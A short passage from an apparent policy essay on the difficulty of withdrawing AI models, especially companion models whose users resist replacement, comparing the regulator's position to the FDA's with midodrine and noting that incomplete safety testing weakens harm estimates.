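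Reluctance to withdraw a model may be strongest for AI companions. A programmer may find that another model works just as well, but people who felt close to GPT-4o didn't accept GPT-5 as a substitute, even though it was more capable. The likely harms, such as dependence or loneliness, develop slowly and are hard to prove. A regulator would have to weigh weak evidence of harm against users who insist that the model helps them. The FDA was in a similar position with midodrine.

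In all these cases the regulator needs to know roughly how much harm the fault does. Companies can estimate what a withdrawal would cost them, and companion users can describe what they would lose. If the developer never finished its safety tests, nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm, which favors keeping the model.
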